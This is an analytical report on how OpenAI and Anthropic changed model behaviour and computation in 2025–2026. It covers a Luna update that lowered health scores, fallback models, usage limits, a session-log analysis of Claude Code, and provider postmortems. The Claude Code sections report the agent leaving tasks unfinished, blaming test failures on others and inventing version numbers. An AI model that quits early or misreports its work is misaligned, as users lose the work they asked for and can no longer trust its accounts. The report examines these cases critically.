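Most of these records describe a change in computation but don't establish its effect on quality. One exception is an update to GPT-6 Luna, the model for people who use ChatGPT on the free and Go plans or without signing in. OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 and replaced the Luna version on 29 October. On the same day, it published an addendum to Luna's system card that compares the old and new versions.

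Infobae (2026) reports the results. In the health tests the average answer shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, or about 12%, and the scores fell too:

| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

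HealthBench is OpenAI's own set of health questions, scored out of 100. The main score fell by about 4% of its earlier value, and the score on the hard questions fell by 16%. As in the routing experiments, much of the decline on difficult requests does not show in the average.

Chance is unlikely to explain all of these falls. The addendum gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version's MentalHealthBench score. If the old version's standard error was similar, the fall of 3.05 points is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference. A difference that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if the two versions performed equally well. The other four scores also fell, but the tests overlap in subject, so they are not independent evidence.

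The new version also had higher rates of factual error on all six of OpenAI's measures, though OpenAI shows these rates only in a chart. Shortening an answer can raise the share of its claims that are wrong without adding mistakes. If an answer has 2 errors in 20 claims, dropping 4 correct claims raises the rate from 10% to 12.5%. But the share of answers with at least one error should fall when answers get shorter, and OpenAI used both kinds of measure for GPT-5. If the six measures for Luna also included both kinds, shorter answers alone would not explain why all six rose.

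The 29 October version made more factual errors than the mid-October one, but still fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. Whether someone on the free plan could say that ChatGPT had become more accurate therefore depended on when they had started using it.

OpenAI said it wanted more concise answers and less flattery, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. Neither outlet reports that OpenAI gave cost as a reason. The company had other grounds for reducing flattery, since Arizona's attorney general had sued it on 14 October, alleging that it had concealed features that make ChatGPT extremely agreeable in order to keep people using it.

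Most of the shortening must have come from elsewhere in the answer, because removing a compliment such as "Excellent question!" saves only 19 characters and the average answer lost 391. At about four characters per token, 391 characters are roughly 100 tokens. If the model answers without reasoning first, that is about 12% of the tokens it has to generate, a useful saving for a provider whose free users can send unlimited text messages.

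There is therefore good evidence that Luna's update lowered quality on OpenAI's tests, but little evidence that it saved money. OpenAI told readers of the release notes that answers would be shorter and less flattering, but reported the errors and the health scores only in a technical addendum.

Plus and Pro subscribers kept GPT-6 Sol as their main model. They got the new Luna only after using up their GPT-6 messages, so an update to the free product also changed paying users' fallback model.

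### Fallback models and visible limits

When users reach a usage limit, a fallback model lets them continue the conversation, which many will prefer to being told to come back later. But they may not notice the switch, or may not know how much weaker the replacement is.

In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for GPT-5.4 Thinking on paid plans. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that GPT-5.4 mini would not appear in the model menu. A subscriber who wanted to compare the two models in ChatGPT would therefore have had to use up the GPT-5.4 Thinking allowance first.

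Codex's arrangement was more transparent. From November 2025, OpenAI offered users who reached 90% of their five-hour allowance a switch to GPT-5-Codex-Mini, a smaller model that provided up to four times as much usage. They could accept the weaker model for routine work or keep the last 10% for something difficult. OpenAI saved computing power either way, but users knowingly chose whether to switch.

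On 9 September 2026, OpenAI stopped using a mini voice model as a fallback for Plus and Pro users who reached their limit, which makes the limit easier to notice. Plus users got up to three hours a day with the full model. Go subscribers, who also pay, lost access to the full model and got three hours with the mini version instead. OpenAI's announcement named the plans and models affected, so customers could judge the new offer.

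Providers can also do the opposite and offer more messages with a cheaper model. In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free and Go users and promised them unlimited text chats, with a "Think" button for harder questions. The Decoder described the result as more chats but a weaker model. Luna is weaker than Sol, which paying users received, but it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, so that comparison does not by itself establish that free users got worse answers than before. They did benefit from no longer having to wait for a limit to reset.

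Usage limits are the most open form of rationing. Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in July 2025, a month before they took effect, and expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It later tightened its limits at peak hours too. Weekly limits restrain people who run agents day and night, while peak-hour limits shift work to times when chips would otherwise be idle. Either kind of limit can interrupt a long task before it is finished.

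Users can resist such limits because they notice them. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI reopened its $200 Pro plan to new subscribers and said in its release notes that the included allowances were "changing" and that it would email details to those affected. This change was the halving mentioned in the second section, and OpenAI cancelled it on 29 October. Subscribers who still had the higher allowance kept it, and OpenAI doubled the allowance of those on the lower one. It also doubled the Codex and Work allowances on its $100 and $500 plans.

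The reversal fits the earlier argument that competition protects usage allowances better than it protects quality. Nobody outside OpenAI could have complained as precisely about the January cut in thinking time as about a change in allowances.

### Retiring models to free computing

OpenAI has sometimes cited limited computing capacity as its reason for restricting or retiring a model. In August 2025 it limited GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers "due to GPUs". In May 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in 30 days and o3 in 90 days so that it could better serve its newer models. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol on 23 December 2026. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes the company as saying that retiring older models "frees up compute so more people can use our more capable models".

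The explanation makes technical sense even if few people use the old model, because a model with few users runs in small batches, which use more chip time per token. In the first section's example, each token took 0.016 milliseconds of chip time with 310 users in a batch, but would take 0.5 milliseconds, about 31 times as much, with only 10. OpenAI described the models it retired in May as having limited usage, so moving their users to a busier model could save computing even if the newer model does more arithmetic per token.

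Users still have to switch models when the one they use is retired. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. GPT-4o, which Altman had restored after the protests of August 2025, left ChatGPT in February 2026, although developers could still use it. According to TechRadar's sources on X and Reddit, some people who rely on GPT-5.6 said the newer models summarise too much, write less well or are less useful for cybersecurity research. These comments are weak evidence of a general decline, but better evidence that a model can suit most people while being worse than the old one for someone with a particular use.

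OpenAI has cited computing resources when it withdrew a model or restricted access to one, changes that users would have noticed anyway. When it changed defaults, it cited speed, choice or style. Those reasons may be sincere, since a shorter answer arrives sooner and many people prefer it. But a company that wanted to save computing without drawing attention to it would give the same reasons.

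## Session logs: reduced thinking and unfinished agent work in Claude Code

OpenAI's release notes show when ChatGPT changed, but not how the changes affected people's work. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can check for such effects themselves because it saves a log of each session on their computers, including the files the agent read, the edits it made and the messages it wrote. In April 2026, an analysis of thousands of these logs appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. It concluded that Claude had begun to reason less and leave work unfinished.

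### How an agent run ends early

At each step of an agent's loop, the model replies with either a tool call, such as a request to read a file, or a plain message. The loop continues until the model sends a plain message, which returns control to the user. There is normally no independent check that the task is complete, so the run ends even if the message only suggests pausing halfway through the job.

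A run can also end when it reaches a cap on steps or tokens, or the subscriber's usage limit. Techzine reported that in spring 2026 Anthropic let saved context expire sooner, which made some subscribers use up their limits faster.

Sometimes the harness drops part of the session history, as Claude Code did when a bug in March cleared the model's earlier reasoning. Without the original instructions or its own plan, the model may treat a partial result as the whole job.

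Hitting a cap usually leaves an error or an "incomplete" status in the log. But when a model stops on its own, the log looks the same whether or not it finished the task. To count premature stops, someone has to compare the last message with the assignment, or have a program search the message for phrases that suggest unfinished work.

### Who wrote the analysis

Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed the analysis as a bug report in early April. She posted it under the account name StellarAccident, which she had linked to on LinkedIn three weeks earlier, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. Her conclusion that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering" spread widely, and Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) grouped it with weeks of similar complaints on X, Reddit and GitHub.

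Most likely, the logs were Ben Vanik's, Claude did the counting and the writing, and Laurenzo published the result, though TechRadar attributes the analysis to AMD. Vanik, a developer, posted a copy as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), with a note that Claude had produced it from "my extensive data". A closing passage in Claude's voice adds that Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the logs with tools that "Ben" built. Laurenzo supported the analysis by reporting that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences.

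The numbers come from one developer's work on a few related projects, not from a survey of AMD's engineers. Claude took part in the analysis, which is a reason to check the arithmetic, and some of it is wrong. The closing passage includes a plea to restore Claude's ability to think, but the plea is not evidence that Claude's thinking was reduced, since the passage also includes an admission that Claude cannot tell from the inside how deeply it is reasoning.

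### Estimating the length of hidden reasoning

Anthropic calls a model's reasoning "thinking", and Claude Code saves each stretch of it as a thinking block. Until early March 2026, a block contained readable text and a long string of characters called a signature. Between 5 and 12 March, the text disappeared from all new blocks, leaving only the signature.

*The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, a blog post based on Anthropic's documentation, explains that the signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form. Anthropic holds the key, and the readable text was only a summary. Encryption hides a message's content but usually not its length, so a long signature suggests long reasoning.

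In 7,146 blocks that had both a text and a signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Signature length thus accounts for about 94% of the variation in text length (0.971 squared). The analysis then estimated the length of each missing text by dividing its signature length by about 2.65. A signature of 1,560 characters, for example, corresponds to about 589 characters of thinking.

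| Period in 2026 | Estimated median length of a thinking block | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 characters | baseline |
| Late February | 720 | −67% |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 | −75% |
| From 12 March | 600 | −73% |

The estimate for the period after 12 March depends on Anthropic having kept the signature's format the same when it removed the text. The 67% fall does not depend on this, because every block still had its text in late February. That figure would be misleading only if Anthropic had started to summarise the reasoning more briefly, but in that case the signatures should not have shrunk along with the text.

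### What the agent did differently

The logs cover 6,852 sessions from 30 January to 1 April. In the same weeks in which the thinking blocks got shorter, the agent's way of working changed too:

| Measure | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 Mar | 8 to 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
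| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it first can easily break something. For example, Vanik's agents inserted new code between a function and the comment that described it, and used abbreviated names that his written rules forbade. The share of changes that replaced a whole file instead of a few lines also rose, from 4.9% in the good period to 10.0% after 8 March.

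Vanik wrote a script to stop the agents from quitting. It ran whenever Claude was about to return control to him and searched Claude's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point", "should I continue" and "not caused by my changes". If it found one, it blocked the stop and prompted Claude to continue. It let Claude stop on the next attempt to prevent an endless loop.

The script was triggered 173 times after 8 March, peaking at 43 on 18 March. The breakdown by type adds up to only 149. Of those, 73 were attempts to blame a failure on something else, rather than to quit early. In another 62, Claude asked whether to continue, declared a stopping point or suggested a new session. The daily counts add up to 176, so the analysis contains three different totals for the same log.

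### What Anthropic said it had changed

Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on GitHub and reposted his answer on the forum Hacker News. He treated the disappearance of the thinking text and its shorter length as separate matters.

According to Cherny, hiding the text changed only the display, and the model went on reasoning as before. Claude Code had begun sending requests to Anthropic's servers to leave out the summaries, which made replies faster, and users could switch them back on. The figures from the logs fit this account, since the blocks shrank in February, when all the text was visible, and stayed about the same length as the text disappeared in March. Cherny also suggested that Claude might have mistaken missing text for missing reasoning when it analysed the logs, but this is a weak objection to the 67% estimate because that estimate dates from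 before any text was missing.

Anthropic presumably also saves the cost of generating the summaries, without reducing the reasoning behind the answer. But hiding the summaries can still make the work worse, because users who relied on them to supervise the agent catch mistakes later. One person who replied to Cherny said he stopped Claude whenever he saw it thinking in the wrong direction. Another ran a program that interrupted his agents when words such as "pragmatic" appeared in their reasoning.

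Cherny attributed the shorter reasoning to two changes. The first came on 9 February, when Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 and made adaptive thinking the default in place of Claude Code's fixed reasoning budget. The model now decides how long to reason on each turn and can skip reasoning altogether. This saves tokens on trivial steps such as opening a file, and Cherny wrote that it tended to work better than fixed budgets. However, the model has to recognise a hard step before working on it, which is also difficult for routers.

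The other change, which took effect on 3 March, made medium effort the default for Opus 4.6. Cherny called this level a sweet spot on the "intelligence-latency/cost curve" for most users. So Anthropic considered cost as well as slow replies, although Cherny may have meant users' token allowances as much as Anthropic's computing bill.

Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had made the change quietly to save tokens, while a spokesperson pointed out that the changelog listed it. Cherny added that Claude Code had shown the effort level the first few times people opened the program, in addition to the dialog. One user replied that he noticed the change only when output quality "nosedived", and that he lost about a day as a result. Anthropic had announced the medium default, but not every affected user noticed. Cherny mentioned a setting to turn off adaptive thinking, but no comparable notice about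 it inside the product.

### Turns without any reasoning

Cherny's first reply suggested that people who wanted more reasoning could raise the effort setting. A few hours later, he reported a problem that this would not fix, after a user sent him five transcripts of sessions that had gone wrong. All the requests had used high effort, so the medium default was not to blame. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including a version number for the payment service Stripe and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

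Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and said Anthropic was investigating. In the meantime, he recommended turning off adaptive thinking, which restores the fixed reasoning budget.

This is direct evidence from inside the company that a feature meant to match reasoning to the task sometimes failed to do so, but it does not yet prove that the lack of reasoning caused the errors. If four out of five turns in these sessions had no reasoning because they were routine, three fabricated turns would all lack reasoning about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%), even if reasoning made no difference. Cherny did not say how many of the correct turns also had none.

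Users who tried his workaround disagreed about whether it helped. One said it made a huge difference. Another got similarly poor results with adaptive thinking off, sent in more transcripts, and concluded that the workaround didn't fix the problem.

A complaint from outside Claude Code also suggests that the medium default was not the whole problem. In *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported that agents often did only about 20% of what he asked for. A reply advised him to raise the reasoning level from Cursor's default, which was already high. Claude Code's default could not have caused his problem, since he was using Cursor, though a single report like this could be bad luck.

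### How far the logs support the diagnosis

Cherny's replies confirm that Anthropic changed how much Claude reasoned. The analysis's claim that this made Vanik's agents worse is harder to establish, because much else changed in the same weeks.

The good period is short and has little data. Vanik writes that Claude deleted his January logs, which held most of his work, so the baseline starts on 30 January. The published percentages imply that the agents made only about 1,160 edits in the good period, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. File reads per edit averaged 21.8 in the last days of January, 6.3 in the following week and 5.2 in the week after. The steepest fall came before adaptive thinking became the default. Some of the decline may reflect the progress of the work, since programmers also read a lot and edit little when they start on an unfamiliar part of a project. The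 next drop, to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, fits Anthropic's change better.

The model also changed. Adaptive thinking arrived with Opus 4.6, so much of the baseline probably comes from an earlier model that behaved differently. Some of the later work may have come from a weaker model, since InfoQ (2026) reports complaints on Reddit that Claude Code hands parts of a task to the cheaper Haiku. In March, subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) made 26% of Vanik's requests, and the analysis doesn't break down its results by model. The main agent may also seem to be editing an unread file when a subagent has read it and reported back.

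A benchmark could in principle distinguish a change in Claude from a change in Vanik's work. One comparison that circulated in April seemed to show a decline, but the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the two runs used different sets of tasks and scored similarly on the tasks they shared, as Techzine reports.

Vanik also began running more agents at once. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. He could give each agent less attention, and agents working on the same code could interfere with one another's changes. This cannot explain why the agents were already reading less in mid-February. It also doesn't easily explain the interruptions. A developer with more agents to watch would be expected to interrupt each one less often, but Vanik interrupted them about six times as often per tool call as in the good period.

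#### The phrase detector

The analysis compares the script's 173 interventions with none before 8 March. But Vanik built the script because the trouble had begun, and he added each phrase after an incident in which Claude had used it. A script built this way is bound to find more matches after the incidents than before them.

Running the finished list of phrases over the older logs would have been a fair test. At the March rate, the roughly 16,000 tool calls from the good period would have produced 25 to 30 matches, so finding none would have been strong evidence of a change. The analysis reports zero matches for that period without stating whether anyone ran this search.

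The script also flags harmless messages, because it matches "known issue", "future work" and "next session" anywhere in Claude's final message. It treats every claim that a fault existed earlier as an excuse, on the grounds that all tests passed before Claude started. But "not caused by my changes" could sometimes be true when several agents are changing the same code.

The words in Vanik's own prompts are even weaker evidence. His use of "simplest", which he associated with Claude's shortcuts, rose by 642%, but this works out to about 4 uses before 8 March and 18 after. The overall ratio of positive to negative words fell from 4.4 to 3.0, which is good evidence that he was less happy with Claude but doesn't show why.

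#### What happened on 8 March

The analysis often uses 8 March as its dividing line because complaints about quality appeared that day. More than half of the new thinking blocks that day were missing their text, but the blocks were about as long afterwards as in the weeks just before. Their estimated median length rose from 553 to 589 characters during working hours and fell from 607 to 485 in the evening and at night.

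Claude may even have reasoned more often after 8 March. The published figures imply about 6,100 thinking blocks and 125,000 tool calls before that date, and about 11,750 blocks and 110,000 tool calls after it. That is a rise from about 5 blocks per 100 tool calls to about 11, though gaps in the logs could distort the comparison. Interruptions tripled after the same date, so shorter thinking blocks cannot be the main reason for the worst weeks.

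The medium effort default is a more plausible cause. Lower effort also means fewer tool calls, so the agent will probably read fewer files before it edits. But the analysis doesn't record which effort setting Vanik's sessions used. The bug that removed earlier reasoning appeared too late in March to have started the problems.

#### Busy hours

Some users suspected that Anthropic reduced Claude's reasoning when its servers were busy. Thariq Shihipar, a member of the Claude Code team, denied that the company weakens its models to handle peak loads. After 8 March, thinking blocks were 17.7% shorter in the evening and at night than in Vanik's working hours. If Anthropic had weakened its models during American office hours, the blocks should have been shortest during those hours.

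The analysis includes a more complicated version of the theory, in which Anthropic rations reasoning according to load. Its evidence is that the longest hourly median signature length was 2.6 times the shortest before 8 March and 8.8 times the shortest afterwards. But the larger ratio comes from the hour after 1 a.m., which has only 13 thinking blocks. Without that hour and the one after 6 a.m., which has 50, the remaining, better-sampled hours have medians from 988 to 2,616 characters, the same ratio of 2.6 as before 8 March.

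The analysis also lists 5 p.m. as the worst hour, although its table shows shorter thinking at 7 p.m. and 9 p.m., both of which have more blocks. With adaptive thinking, reasoning length depends on the task, so it will differ between hours if Vanik did different work in the evening than in the afternoon. The logs contain no good evidence of throttling at busy times, though one developer's sessions could not rule it out for everyone.

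#### The cost of bad work

According to the analysis, reducing reasoning does not save Anthropic money, because agents that make mistakes need many more attempts. Vanik's usage rose from 1,498 requests in February to 119,341 in March. At the prices the analysis assumes, this usage was worth $345 in February and $42,121 in March, while he paid $400 in subscription fees each month. The analysis attributes a five- to tenfold increase to the additional agents and most of the rest to wasted work.

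The February request count cannot be complete. Vanik typed 5,608 prompts that month, and each prompt needs at least one request, so requests rose at most about 21-fold from February to March. After accounting for the growth in the number of agents, waste could explain at most a two- to fourfold increase. It could also explain none, because agents usually make many requests per prompt. If they made as many per prompt in February as in March, the total number of requests hardly changed.

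The general argument is still sound, because retries cost money. A provider could lose money by reducing reasoning for someone with Vanik's workload and still save money on the many users whose tasks need little reasoning.

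## Provider investigations: what companies found behind the complaints

Users can count how often an agent reads a file, but only the provider can see which server handled a request and with which settings. When complaints persisted, Anthropic searched its own systems and published some of what it found, in September 2025 and again in April 2026. OpenAI did the same for its coding agent Codex in October 2025. Each time, the company concluded that at least some users had been right.

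### Server faults at Anthropic in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problems to three faults in the company's servers, which overlapped at the end of the month:

| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
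| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 to 28 August | not given |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | not given |
| Faulty selection of tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | late August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | not given |

Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once. Some ordinary requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers unintentionally sent many more of them there. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% two days later.

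About 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect that many people because each person sends so many. Even at a constant 0.8%, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The errors also came in clusters because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the message before, so one user could have a whole bad session while a colleague noticed nothing.

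The corrupted output came from a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. Claude occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The faulty token selection was harder to notice, and its cause was much harder to find. When Claude generates text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the server draws one at random. To keep nonsense out of the draw, the server considers only the most likely tokens, whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 99%. Finding these tokens requires sorting probabilities that are spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a fast shortcut called approximate top-k, which should make mistakes only among very unlikely tokens.

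In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding a fault in the shortcut the servers used to find the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. For example, if Claude gave a closing bracket a probability of 95%, the server could leave out the bracket and sample from the tokens that made up the remaining 5%.

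The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault only for Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the new code there too, as a precaution.

This fault made some answers worse, an accidental result of trying to reduce serving costs. Anthropic had chosen the shortcut because it was faster than an exact calculation, and it should not have affected the answers. During the investigation, engineers found that the exact method no longer slowed the servers much, so they switched to it and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

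### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic checks server changes with benchmarks and safety tests and releases them to a small group first, but none of this caught the faults. The company gives several reasons, including that its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

A benchmark can easily miss a fault like the routing error. As a rough example, suppose Claude normally gets 80% of 500 questions right, but only 60% of those that go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the score falls by 0.16 points. If 16% are affected, as in the worst hour, it falls by 3.2 points. Two runs of such a benchmark typically differ by about 2.5 points by chance, so even a test in that hour might not have revealed the fault. A test that bypassed the software that distributes requests would have shown no drop. Anthropic has since promised to run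 evaluations continuously on the servers that answer its customers.

Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations, especially ones users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not look at the bad answers people were describing. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

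### The denial that quality depends on load

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log on its status page, records what the company told users during its investigation. On 9 September, Anthropic announced that it had fixed two bugs, one affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The notice didn't mention the corrupted output, which Anthropic had already fixed, or that the routing error had reached 16% of requests nine days earlier.

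In the same notice, Anthropic wrote that "we never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors". Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, took this as a direct answer to users who accused Anthropic of weakening Claude to save money. In its full report on 17 September, Anthropic put it more strongly: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

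The faults support the denial for these weeks, because inserting Thai words into English answers saves no money, and sending a short question to a server built for very long texts does not obviously save any either.

However, quality may have varied with load by accident. The faulty shortcut caused errors only at certain batch sizes, and a server's batches grow when more people use it. Anthropic does not report which sizes caused errors, so it is unclear whether quality was better or worse at busy hours. A user who found Claude less reliable at a particular time of day could have been right, even though Anthropic had no policy of reducing quality to save resources.

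### Changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Half a year later, the complaints about Claude Code led to another investigation. This time Anthropic found no fault in its servers or in the models. The causes were the three changes to the harness mentioned in the first section, which also affected its agent Cowork but not developers who used the API directly:

| Change | Dates | Deliberate? | Stated aim | Effect according to Anthropic |
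|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Yes, with a small loss expected | Shorter waits, fewer tokens | Slightly lower intelligence |
| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | The clearing was, the repeated clearing was a bug | Cheaper and faster return to a session | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Word limits on replies | 16 to 20 April | Yes, with no loss expected | Less verbose replies | 3% drop on one evaluation |

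Anthropic lowered the default effort to trade some quality for speed. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster on most tasks, and the lower setting avoided the occasional very long waits at high effort. Anthropic now calls this "the wrong tradeoff", because users told it they would rather start with the more capable setting and lower it for simple tasks. After reversing the change, it set the default for the newer Opus 4.7 even higher, at "xhigh". It has not published how much quality medium effort lost or how much time it saved, so outsiders can't judge whether the original decision was reasonable.

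#### The bug that erased reasoning

Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so that later responses can draw on the reasons for earlier edits. This adds to the text the server must process again when a user returns after a long break and the cached results are gone. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* repeats an extreme example from Cherny, in which a user with 900,000 tokens of history returns after an hour and the server has to process all of them again. At the current prices for Opus 5.5, writing that much text to the cache costs $4.50, while reading it from an existing cache costs $0.18. Anthropic therefore decided to remove old reasoning one time, when a user resumed an idle session.

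On each turn, the bug deleted all of Claude's reasoning except the latest block. For example, if Claude had decided not to change a function because another program depended on it, a turn later it would see the function but not the reason for leaving it alone, and might rewrite it. If the user sent a message while Claude was still using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning behind the step it was taking.

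The bug probably made Claude more expensive to serve. A cache works only if the beginning of the text stays the same, so removing a block of reasoning forced the server to process much of the history again at each request. Anthropic believes this is why some subscribers reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. The change was meant to save tokens, but it reduced quality while increasing computation, which is strong evidence that Anthropic did not intend the reduction in quality.

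Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of tests all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

Idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, are normal for some people. Willison, an independent developer, had 11 of them open when he read the report and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions. Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, which should help it find such problems.

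#### The word limits

The word limits shipped on the same day as Opus 4.7, which Anthropic describes as more verbose than its predecessor. The instruction limited the model to 100 words in final responses and 25 words between tool calls. Engineers found the 3% drop when they removed lines from the instructions one by one and ran a wider range of evaluations. One evaluation fell by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

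That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who runs many evaluations will probably see a drop in one of them by chance. If the instruction had no effect, 20 evaluations like the hypothetical 500-question benchmark above would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one drop of 3 points or more. The chance that at least one evaluation would drop that far for both of two models is about one in four. Anthropic has not published how many evaluations it ran or how large they were, and the result would be stronger evidence if they were larger. Withdrawing the instruction still made sense because it had little downside, but the evidence that the instruction did much harm is weak.

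#### Complaints that the three changes do not explain

These changes account for many but not all of the complaints. Users had begun to report problems by early March. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained of two weeks of sloppy work even though he had set the effort to maximum. The lower default can't have caused that, but the bug could have, since the article appeared on 14 April, four days after the fix.

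Nothing in the table applies to the weeks before 4 March, when session logs already showed shorter reasoning. Adaptive thinking was already the default by then, and Cherny said in April that Anthropic was investigating failures in adaptive thinking. The report that followed about two weeks later does not mention it.

### Whether users knew about the lower effort

Besides the dialog it describes inside Claude Code, Anthropic notified users in the release note. In that note, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, Anthropic announced medium effort for Max and Team subscribers, called it "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness", and explained how to change the setting.

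Many users nevertheless complained that Anthropic had not drawn their attention to the change. Both accounts can be true, because people who start a coding agent many times a day tend to dismiss whatever delays their work, and few read release notes. Even someone who read the notice could reasonably have concluded that nothing important had changed, since "sweet spot" suggests an improvement, while Anthropic's tests had found a small loss of intelligence.

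After the first complaints, Anthropic added a startup notice and a selector that made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. They may have been satisfied with it, or they may have assumed, as people usually do with a default, that the company had chosen the best setting for them. Usage data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The notice would have been little use to some customers. Nolan reports that people on the Pro plan could not change the default effort in Cowork or Claude's desktop app at the time.

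Anthropic therefore disclosed the change to the default, but gave users too little information to see what they were losing. It does not mention announcing the word limits at the time, although they were just as deliberate. One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that a company that publishes benchmark results should at least tell users when it changes the instructions those results depended on.

Anthropic has since created an account on X to explain such decisions. Its release digest, *Week 22 · May 25–29, 2026* (2026), states the default effort of the new Opus 4.8 in the same paragraph that introduces the model.

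### Speed, tokens or scarce chips

Anthropic's explanation changed over several weeks. The company first said it could not reproduce the problems (Fortune, 2026). Executives then defended the changes as responses to slow replies and to feedback about token use, and the company finally admitted to missteps on 23 April (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). Some users felt "gaslit". The sequence looks bad, but it is also what one would expect if the company learned about its own bug in April.

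The two stated reasons are compatible, since less reasoning saves both time and tokens. Anthropic says that medium effort "helped maximize users' usage limits", and the saving in tokens benefits the company as well as its subscribers.

Sceptics suspect that Anthropic's own savings mattered more than latency. InfoQ quotes a Hacker News commenter who thought that Anthropic wanted to spend as little as possible on idle sessions and that latency was "a convenient excuse". The commentator Alderson sees the medium effort default as one of several measures against a shortage of computing capacity. The release note is partly consistent with this view, since the same version of Claude Code removed Opus 4 and 4.1 and moved their users to Opus 4.6, which gave that model fuller batches.

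Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours". Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that in late March the company told subscribers their allowances would run out faster at busy times. Some heavy users found that a five-hour allowance lasted 20 minutes. The caching bug began to waste tokens in the same week, so subscribers could not tell whether the announced restriction or the bug was using up their allowances.

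Anthropic's shortage of chips probably did not force it to lower Claude Code's effort. The company restored high effort on 7 April and introduced xhigh for Opus 4.7 nine days later, but it announced the deal that relieved the shortage, to rent Elon Musk's Colossus 1 data centre, only in May. If it had lacked the chips to run Claude Code at high effort, it could hardly have restored that setting a month earlier. More likely, saving tokens was one of several advantages of lower effort, and Anthropic gave up that saving when customers objected.

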